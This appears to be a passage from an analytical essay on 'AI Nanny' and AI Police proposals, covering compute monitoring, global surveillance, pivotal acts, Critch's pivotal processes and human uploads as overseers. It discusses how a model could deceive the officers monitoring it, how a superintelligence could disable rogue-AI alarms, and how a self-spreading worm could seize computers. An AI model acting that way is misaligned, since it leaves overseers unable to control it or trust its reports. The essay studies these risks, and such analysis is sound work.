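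The draft treaty therefore also restricts research into better algorithms. But researchers can share an algorithm in a conversation or a short file, so enforcing this rule again means watching researchers. AI that can do such research makes enforcement even harder, because a list of human experts would no longer cover every possible source of a breakthrough.

Inspectors could also miss projects that build on downloadable models. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, nobody can recall every copy. A covert project could start from published weights and skip the long training run that inspectors are best able to notice. It might still need many chips to make the model much more capable, but probably fewer than a project that started from scratch.

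Monitoring chips is therefore most useful while dangerous AI still requires a large industrial effort. If a few dozen ordinary chips become enough to build it, the police will have to go back to watching a huge number of people, which produces many false alarms.

### Who would control the police?

Turchin accepts that a successful takeover could lead to a global totalitarian government. He fears that this government would be extremely corrupt and eventually fail catastrophically, and that people fighting it might turn to catastrophic terrorism. It also might not foresee new dangers without more advanced AI, but building that AI would require it to solve the control problem it had taken over the world to avoid.

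He also doubts that the people in charge would care much about superintelligence. He thinks nationalist or sectarian goals are more likely to motivate a takeover. Officials might also use the government's AI for themselves, in what he calls a "mafia-state", where the rulers mainly want to stay in power and make money in the short term. Turchin still expects such a government to restrict other people's AI, because it would have seen how powerful AI can be. But a ruler who wants to prevent competition may be willing to take risks with his own projects, and no one could stop him.

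A government like this could last a very long time. An 80,000 Hours article on "stable totalitarianism" lists three things that have kept totalitarian rulers from holding power forever: foreign enemies, resistance at home, and the problem of succession. A world government would have no foreign enemies, and its surveillance would make resistance harder. An AI that continued to enforce a dead ruler's wishes might solve the problem of succession.

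The article roughly estimates the chance of stable totalitarianism in about the next century at below 1%. That figure is not very reassuring here, because it factors in the likelihood that nobody gets close enough to try. For a dictator who has the necessary technology and does try, the estimate is 5%, partly on the assumption that the rest of the world would resist, but Turchin's plan would already have defeated the rest of the world. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, argues that tyranny by the people who control AI may not be much better than the AI catastrophe, in which case the plan might achieve very little.

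AI Police would also be well suited to suppressing dissent. If 99 of every 100 suspects are innocent, an official can add a journalist or a political opponent to the list without anyone noticing. Secrecy makes this easier. In New Orleans, the head of the city council's criminal justice committee had never heard of the Palantir program, and neither had several defense lawyers whose clients it might have affected. Two weeks after Winston's investigation appeared, the mayor's office said it would not renew the arrangement, but a police force with no blind spots would have known about the investigation before it was published.

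### Bostrom's case for surveillance

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has made the best-known argument that some dangers might justify surveillance on this scale. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he suggests that technology may reach a level at which civilization will almost certainly be destroyed unless governments become far better at policing individuals and cooperating with each other. He imagines a world in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. If even one person in a million wanted to use one, that would be about 8,000 people at today's population. The threat of punishment would not deter all of them, so the police would have to catch them while they were still preparing.

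Bostrom illustrates this with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI reviews the recordings as they come in and alerts human officers to anything suspicious. He calculates that the system would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of the world's economic output. He also thinks that after a few cities had been destroyed, the public might strongly support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter, which is almost exactly the ratio in the invented example above.

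He says only that the reason for building such a system is about as strong as the hypothesis is probable. He does not claim that the world is vulnerable in this way, or that the benefits of surveillance outweigh its dangers. He allows that the hypothesis is compatible with one superpower being dominant enough to impose a solution on everyone else, which is close to Turchin's plan.

Bostrom's argument supports AI Police only if individuals or small groups can build a superintelligence. If only states and large companies can, he is much less sure that watching ordinary people would help, and he thinks better domestic surveillance could worsen conflict between states. So the argument becomes stronger as training becomes cheaper, which is also when chip monitoring stops working.

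The economist Robin Hanson replied in a 2018 blog post, also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, that Bostrom looks harder for new benefits of stronger government than for new dangers. Hanson also had not seen any data showing that small groups were becoming more destructive over time. The lack of a past trend is fair evidence against Bostrom's general worry, but it cannot rule out Turchin's concern that one new technology could change everything.

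Ćirković argues in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that surveillance could create the people it is supposed to catch. The effect is named after a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who suffers under a totalitarian government and later invites aliens to invade Earth. Ćirković fears a vicious circle in which more policing radicalizes more people, which then seems to justify more policing. A novel is weak evidence for how often this would happen. But if a single successful covert project would defeat the policing, even a rare effect could matter, especially if it radicalized AI researchers.

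Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, object to the idea of protecting "humanity" as a whole. They think it could let a global security elite pursue the interests of dominant powers while claiming to act for everyone. This danger is plain in Turchin's plan, because a single superpower takes over the world and then decides what counts as a threat to it.

### Could countries agree to it?

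Turchin and colleagues doubt that countries will set up the police by agreement, though an agreement would weaken many of these objections. They argue that an AI Nanny may require a united world government, which is unlikely to appear peacefully under present conditions. They also consider a United Nations agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. The new agency would have to act much faster than that one does and be able to use force, possibly including cyberweapons or even nuclear weapons. They conclude that it would amount to a world government for containing AI.

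They think only a spectacular accident might persuade countries to accept this. Their example is a computer virus that uses narrow AI to hijack hundreds of airplanes and crash them into nuclear power plants. Turchin has similar hopes for his preferred alternative, a UN committee for preventing global risks, but he adds that someone would have to work out how to make it permanent after the fear passed and how to make it act everywhere without exceptions.

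The 2025 draft treaty is less ambitious. Its members would check each other's chips, coordinated by a technical body, and put pressure on other countries through export controls, sanctions and visa bans. No single state would control enforcement, and governments would have a reason to watch each other's laboratories, including those in the most powerful countries. The treaty would work only if the countries with the most chips joined, and those countries have the most to lose by stopping their projects.

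Governments had not agreed to anything like this by late 2026. In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union recognized that the most advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm and promised to cooperate on safety, but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States and China, the two countries that Turchin thought capable of taking over the world with narrow AI, both signed, but the declaration does not let either inspect the other's chips.

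## Can an AI be safe because it is weak and still stop everyone else?

A Nanny has to be weak enough for its makers to control but strong enough to stop everyone who wants to build something stronger. In 2012, two critics of Goertzel's proposal doubted that this was any easier than making a superintelligence safe. In 2022, Yudkowsky argued that no weak AI could do the job. Neither objection was aimed at Turchin's narrow version, which he proposed partly to get around the first.

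### Is a Nanny any easier to build?

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, both then at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, suspected that a Nanny AI was "FAI-complete" (FAI stands for friendly AI), or nearly so. They borrowed "complete" from computer science, where a solution to a complete problem can be used to solve every other problem in its class. So anyone who wanted to build a safe Nanny might first have to solve every problem of building a friendly superintelligence. For example, builders of either would have to specify goals that a powerful machine can pursue without doing something terrible, and keep those goals stable when the machine modifies itself.

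Goertzel had already heard a stronger version of this objection in 2011, when someone told him that a Nanny would be harder to build than a self-improving friendly AI. He found this "wholly implausible". Keeping an AI's goals intact while it radically improves itself raises philosophical and technical problems that may have no full solution, and he thought nobody could remove the uncertainty in creating something far smarter than its makers. A Nanny told not to rewrite itself would be "merely" a very difficult, very large engineering project.

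That deals with self-modification better than with specifying goals, which Goertzel admitted is a tough problem. He thought the difficulty would depend on the AGI's design. He expected the first AGI to have explicit goals that engineers could write down, as in OpenCog, one of the designs he favored. But he conceded that turning an AGI into a Nanny might be harder if its designers had copied the brain and only weakly understood how it worked. Today's leading models are not copies of brains, but his concession seems to fit them better than his expectation of explicit goals, because they learn their behavior from training and their developers only partly understand their inner workings.

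Turchin accepts the objection and concludes that a Nanny should not be superintelligent. In *First human upload as AI Nanny* (2019), a draft companion to his essay, he credits a version of the objection to Rob Bensinger, also of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. But he complains that Bensinger explains it too briefly and that Goertzel's own article presents the counterarguments better.

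Narrow AI avoids most of both problems. A program that flags suspicious chip purchases has to detect them, but it doesn't need a model of human values. It doesn't rewrite itself, and an officer decides what to do about each flag. The goals that matter are then the officer's, which is a political problem rather than a technical one. But this works only while the AI is limited to such jobs, and they may not be enough to stop everyone else from building superintelligence.

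### The missing "pivotal weak act"

People often use "pivotal act" to mean an action taken with powerful AI that prevents others from building a world-destroying AI. Yudkowsky's definition is stricter about the result, requiring the action to make a large positive difference a billion years later, either by guaranteeing a good outcome or by making one much more likely. One example is using an AI to upload fifty researchers and run them at 10,000 times normal speed. They might still fail to solve alignment, but each could do 10,000 years of work on it in one calendar year.

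He compares AI development to drawing cards from a deck in which the aces are superintelligences, some good and some disastrous. He says a joker that permanently stopped anyone from drawing an ace would be enormously significant, but not necessarily good. Turchin's police would have the same effect as that joker if they worked forever. Under the strict definition, they would carry out a pivotal act only if the world did something useful with the delay.

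In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky argues that restraint by the leading developers is not enough. He expects that two years after one of them can destroy the world, five others will be able to. He argues that building only weak, safe AI doesn't help either. A sponge is very safe, but building one does not stop another company from destroying the world six months later.

His usual example of a strong enough act is to "burn all GPUs", the processors that developers use to train most advanced AI. He chose it as a mild overestimate of the power required, not as a recommendation, and he thinks every real candidate is too far outside acceptable opinion to discuss openly.

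A "pivotal weak act" would use an AI that is "passively safe", meaning too weak to be dangerous even if its makers got its goals wrong. Yudkowsky says nobody has found such an act because none exists. People can't stop all their rivals today without AI, because the rivals don't want to be stopped and are about equally capable. The AI therefore has to do something its makers could not have worked out for themselves, which means it is not weak enough to be passively safe.

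He adds that an AI's abilities carry over to similar tasks. Nobody can build an AI that can drive red cars but not blue ones, because both take the same skill. It is also hard to practice, since rivals would notice the first failed attempt to burn all their chips.

Turchin's plan has the same purpose as Yudkowsky's example but uses very different means:

| | Burning all GPUs | Narrow AI Nanny |
|---|---|---|
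| The AI's power | An AGI that can build and direct nanotechnology | Narrow AI, combined with a superpower's data, money and weapons |
| Who acts | The first group with a controllable AGI | Most likely a superpower's intelligence agency |
| What stops rivals | The AI destroys their hardware | The state defeats or intimidates other countries, then polices research |
| How long it lasts | Until people replace the chips, unless something prevents them | As long as the state keeps control |

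### Does a state's power answer Yudkowsky?

Turchin has a partial answer, because most of the power in his plan comes from a state that already exists. The AI could contribute labor, whereas Yudkowsky assumes it has to contribute ideas. Turchin mentions the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, as an example of how much a state could learn about its people even before computers. Stasi officers knew how to listen to telephone calls but could not listen to all of them. A program that transcribed and searched every call would give a state a new ability without being cleverer than an officer. Much of the work of AI Police is like this, and an AI that did it could be passively safe.

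Taking over the world is harder. The United States already has a huge nuclear arsenal, and it still can't order China to close its AI laboratories. The AI would have to give it that power, perhaps by finding nearly every Chinese submarine and mobile launcher. Yudkowsky's assumption of roughly equal opponents describes this situation well. Turchin's answer works best where the opponents are unequal, as with a government and a company on its own territory, but a government can close that company without any AI.

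Codebreaking might be an exception, since a tool could be far better than people at breaking codes and useless at everything else. Such a tool would not turn on its makers, but the plan would still be dangerous, because they could use what they learned from it to start a nuclear war.

Yudkowsky's own standard might allow this. He says he would accept an AGI that carried out a pivotal task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, because he thinks everyone dies otherwise. A reader who is less certain of that has much more reason to object to a nuclear war.

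### Would it still be narrow?

A forum post called *Three Minimum Pivotal Acts Possible by Narrow AI* proposes three acts of the kind Yudkowsky says don't exist. The first uses a "perfect creator", which controls self-replicating nanotechnology and could take apart every AI laboratory on Earth. The second uses a "perfect virus", a worm that gets smarter with each computer it infects until its owner controls them all. The third uses a "perfect manipulator", which would write text so persuasive that the whole world came to care about alignment. The post rates the first as very unlikely and the others as moderately likely. In the first two cases, one human operator would hold back AI while a team of researchers worked on alignment.

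A commenter replied that all three systems would be superintelligent AGIs, because each would have to pursue a goal coherently while dealing with a wide range of problems in the physical world. Nothing like GPT-3, the language model the post used as its example, could do that. The commenter also expected training to produce values in any such system, because values help an agent act effectively. If the developers didn't supply good values, the system would acquire others. Another objection was that someone would probably build a general superintelligence before anyone finished the specialized one. The post's author conceded that narrow superintelligence was "probably not something that can exist".

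One enthusiast's concession in a comment thread is weak evidence for the objection, and systems that play Go far better than any human show that an AI can be both narrow and superhuman. The objection is strongest when one program has to run a whole campaign, as with the perfect virus, which must find targets, get past defenders and adapt when they respond. Turchin's agency has thousands of employees who could do the planning and use separate tools for separate jobs. But some items on his list, such as self-replicating nanoweapons and "robotic minds" for a robot army, look much more like what the commenter had in mind. Competition would also push the agency to hand more of the planning to AI, since people are slow.

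### General models arrived first

Turchin wrote in 2018 that "Narrow AI is advancing while AGI is lagging". The opportunity he saw depended on narrow AI advancing first. By late 2026 the strongest AI systems are general-purpose models, and models of this kind found the cryptographic weaknesses announced in December. Whether or not these models count as AGI, they are very different from the narrow systems Turchin had in mind.

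A state can still train narrow programs to study satellite pictures or financial records, and a collection of these might be enough for its police. A decisive advantage would be harder to gain, because the state would be using narrow tools against rivals with general ones. By Turchin's reasoning, much of the short window in which to gain one has probably passed.

Building the Nanny from general models instead would bring back the alignment problem. The state would have to know that the models would keep to their assigned tasks and report honestly to the officers using them.

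Officers can't check everything that a worldwide surveillance network records, so a model that deceived them could create the blind spot at the center that Turchin worries about. OpenAI found the problem before release, which supports testing. But it had time to wait, and a state that expected its lead to last a year would lose much more by waiting.

### Acts and processes

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, agrees with Yudkowsky that no weak pivotal act exists, but thinks this is a reason for no single group to attempt a pivotal act. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (Critch, 2022), he argued against the idea that a team with an aligned AGI should forcibly shut down all the others. He thinks that merely planning to do this harms the institution planning it.

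*Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (Critch, 2022) describes the harm done when a laboratory intends to burn everyone else's chips. Its competitors will fear that it might destroy the world by mistake, and they will rush to carry out their own pivotal act first. The laboratory also has to hire people willing to violate property laws and national borders. Its chief executive would have to wonder whether one of them might leave with the AGI on a thumb drive and use it against the company for the greater good.

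Critch still wants a large change in humanity's course, but with many institutions sharing the work in what he calls a pivotal process. His example is an "AI immune system", which combines a much more secure internet with a network of devices that use electromagnetic pulses to disable computers running rogue AI. One company could design the devices, and governments could install them on their own territory. He thinks this would be safer because it would happen piece by piece, and easier because it would cause less alarm, but he doesn't predict that it will succeed.

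Yudkowsky replied in a comment on the post that Critch's plan sounded less frightening only because it was vague. He asked who would run the devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused. He wrote that he had talked about burning GPUs "to be frank about these things being scary". Other commenters asked whether a false alarm would lead to an attack on China or Russia.

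They also raised a technical problem that applies to AI Police. A system that looks for rogue AI has to process data from computers it can't trust, using complicated, continually updated software, so a superhuman hacker could probably break into it. Goertzel's Nanny might defend itself, since it is supposed to be smarter than anything it supervises. Turchin's police lack this protection, so a superintelligence that they failed to prevent could disable their alarms.

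Bensinger also replied to Critch. He welcomed processes but objected to treating pivotal acts as villainous. Even if there is only a 10% chance that humanity needs a pivotal act, he argued, people should be able to discuss and prepare for one, or they will have no plan if it turns out to be necessary. He worried that spreading a plan over many institutions would add delays and hide its flaws. He also distinguished being less likely to cause a disaster from being better at preventing one. A project that refuses to attempt a pivotal act may be safer only in the first sense. Similarly, when American regulators blocked COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic, they reduced the harm from bad tests, but the lack of testing did much more harm.

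The disagreement depends heavily on how likely disaster is without a pivotal act. Bensinger expects an AGI to destroy the world within a few years of someone learning to build one, unless a pivotal act or process comes first. Someone who thinks ordinary improvements in safety and regulation can together make disaster much less likely has much less reason to risk a pivotal act. But Critch's point about fear is hard to dismiss for Turchin's plan, even if Bensinger is right about the odds of disaster. A nuclear superpower trying to dominate the world would alarm its rivals far more than a laboratory would, and those rivals also have nuclear weapons.

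### After the chips are gone

Otto Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, argued in 2025 that Yudkowsky's example of an AI burning the world's GPUs leaves out the most important part, which is stopping people from making more. He expects that people who haven't been told why they can't make GPUs will resent the restriction and eventually rebel, so the AI would have to suppress humanity indefinitely. An AI that could do that would have many ways to prevent a rival superintelligence without destroying GPUs. Barten concludes that the traditional pivotal act is fundamentally social and oppressive.

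Turchin is more open about permanent enforcement than people who talk only of destroying hardware. His plan makes it a named stage with a list of duties, and his police could in principle explain themselves to the public. But they would still have to overcome the resistance Barten predicts, and a state that had just conquered everyone could expect a lot of it.

Barten's alternative is a "gentle foom", where "foom" is slang for an AI's sudden, rapid self-improvement. An aligned superintelligence would show the world what it could do without hurting anyone, explain the danger, and switch itself off. People would then be free to decide whether to regulate AI. This avoids the oppression, but it needs an aligned superintelligence, which Turchin assumes nobody can build. A narrow AI could not give the same demonstration. Some of the people watching might also want such a machine for themselves,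 and the world would still need a way to stop them.

### How would the pause end?

Turchin concedes that a world government that developed advanced AI would face the control problem again. A pause helps with this only if people learn enough during it to make advanced AI safe. Yudkowsky thinks they could solve alignment if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries. But he also expects many of the worst problems to appear only in AIs that are already dangerous. For example, an AI may need to be quite capable before it can deceive its developers about its goals. Police who banned all dangerous AIs would prevent a disaster, but they would also keep researchers from studying the problems that need to be fixed.

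The regime could license a few closely guarded projects, as Turchin's last step allows. It would then have to decide when a project had become too dangerous to continue, with no outside power to overrule it. Even without foreign competition, it would still have reasons to hurry. Aging rulers might want medical advances, for instance, and officials might fear that the police were losing control.

Turchin says that we don't have "100 years to sit in a shrine and meditate" on provably safe AI. If his police worked, they would give researchers about that much time, but he doesn't say what researchers should do with it. Goertzel at least limited his Nanny to 200 years, but he answered "I have no effing idea, and that's the whole point" when people asked what would happen afterward.

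### A human upload as Nanny

Turchin proposes a later stage in his draft on uploads. Police and other "drastic control measures" could provide time to scan a human brain and run it as software, and this upload would then become the Nanny. He thinks it would be safer than other kinds of AI because it would already have human values and common sense, and because people know how humans go wrong. Its makers could test it and correct mistakes, whereas he expects the first mistake with another kind of AI to be fatal.

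Turchin would scan the brain of a volunteer who had trained for years in subjects such as moral philosophy, programming and AI safety, and who was comfortable with being copied and restarted. Doctors would euthanize the volunteer before the scan. Turchin recognizes that Western countries would probably not allow this, and that a person who seemed perfect for the job might be a psychopath. He would prefer a council of several minds to a single "AI-president".

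He also lists many ways the upload could fail, including mental illness, love of power, and the feeling of being a prisoner or a slave. Narrow AI would help by recording the upload's thoughts, regulating its emotions and preventing unauthorized copies. Uploading technology is a long way off, since scientists had struggled for decades to model even a nematode worm's tiny nervous system.

Turchin thinks an upload could not start an intelligence explosion, mainly because its own code would be too large and messy for it to improve. He estimates the code at 10^15 bytes and says the upload would have no more working memory than a person. Its makers could run it faster, but he thinks a thousandfold increase in speed would improve its performance by only about log(1000). He does not specify the base of the logarithm, so this could mean 3 (base 10) or about 7 (base e). He also thinks ordinary people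 could still follow the upload's reasoning.

Yudkowsky's fifty uploaded researchers suggest a different answer, because their advantage is speed, which lets them do thousands of years of work in one year. Bensinger likes a similar idea, in which thousands of very fast uploads track AI projects worldwide and intervene before anything dangerous happens. If speed is that useful, an upload could be a very effective Nanny, but at a thousand times normal speed it would produce almost three years of thoughts every day, which its supervisors would have to check.
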